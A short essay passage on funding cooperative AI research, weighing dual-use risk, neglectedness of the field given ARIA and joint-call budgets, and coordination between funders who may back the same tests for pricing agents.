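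Some cooperative research is safer than the rest on this measure. A test that detects price-fixing does little to help a cartel, except perhaps by letting it practise avoiding detection, whereas better methods for making binding promises help cartels as well as honest traders. The foundation refuses to fund general improvements in cooperative ability that lack a clear safety purpose. This is a reasonable precaution, although a strict reading of it could also exclude work that would do more good than harm.

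Charitable and public money also makes the field less neglected. If ARIA and the joint call spent their full budgets evenly over three years, they would spend about $25 million a year. By the 80,000 Hours method, an extra $1 million would increase that by only 4 per cent. The next grant may still achieve a lot, because a young field may lack trained researchers and shared tests, and the first few million dollars can make later projects easier. ARIA's planned research centres could help later projects in this way.

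Funders who look for the same gaps may choose the same projects. Suppose companies will never build a test for pricing agents, but there is a 90 per cent chance that another funder will pay for one that is ready in year 2. A grant that delivers the test now adds 2.8 years, the same as if a company had that chance of building it by then. Funders therefore need to know one another's plans as well as companies' plans, and they can learn a good deal from published lists of projects and rejected topics.
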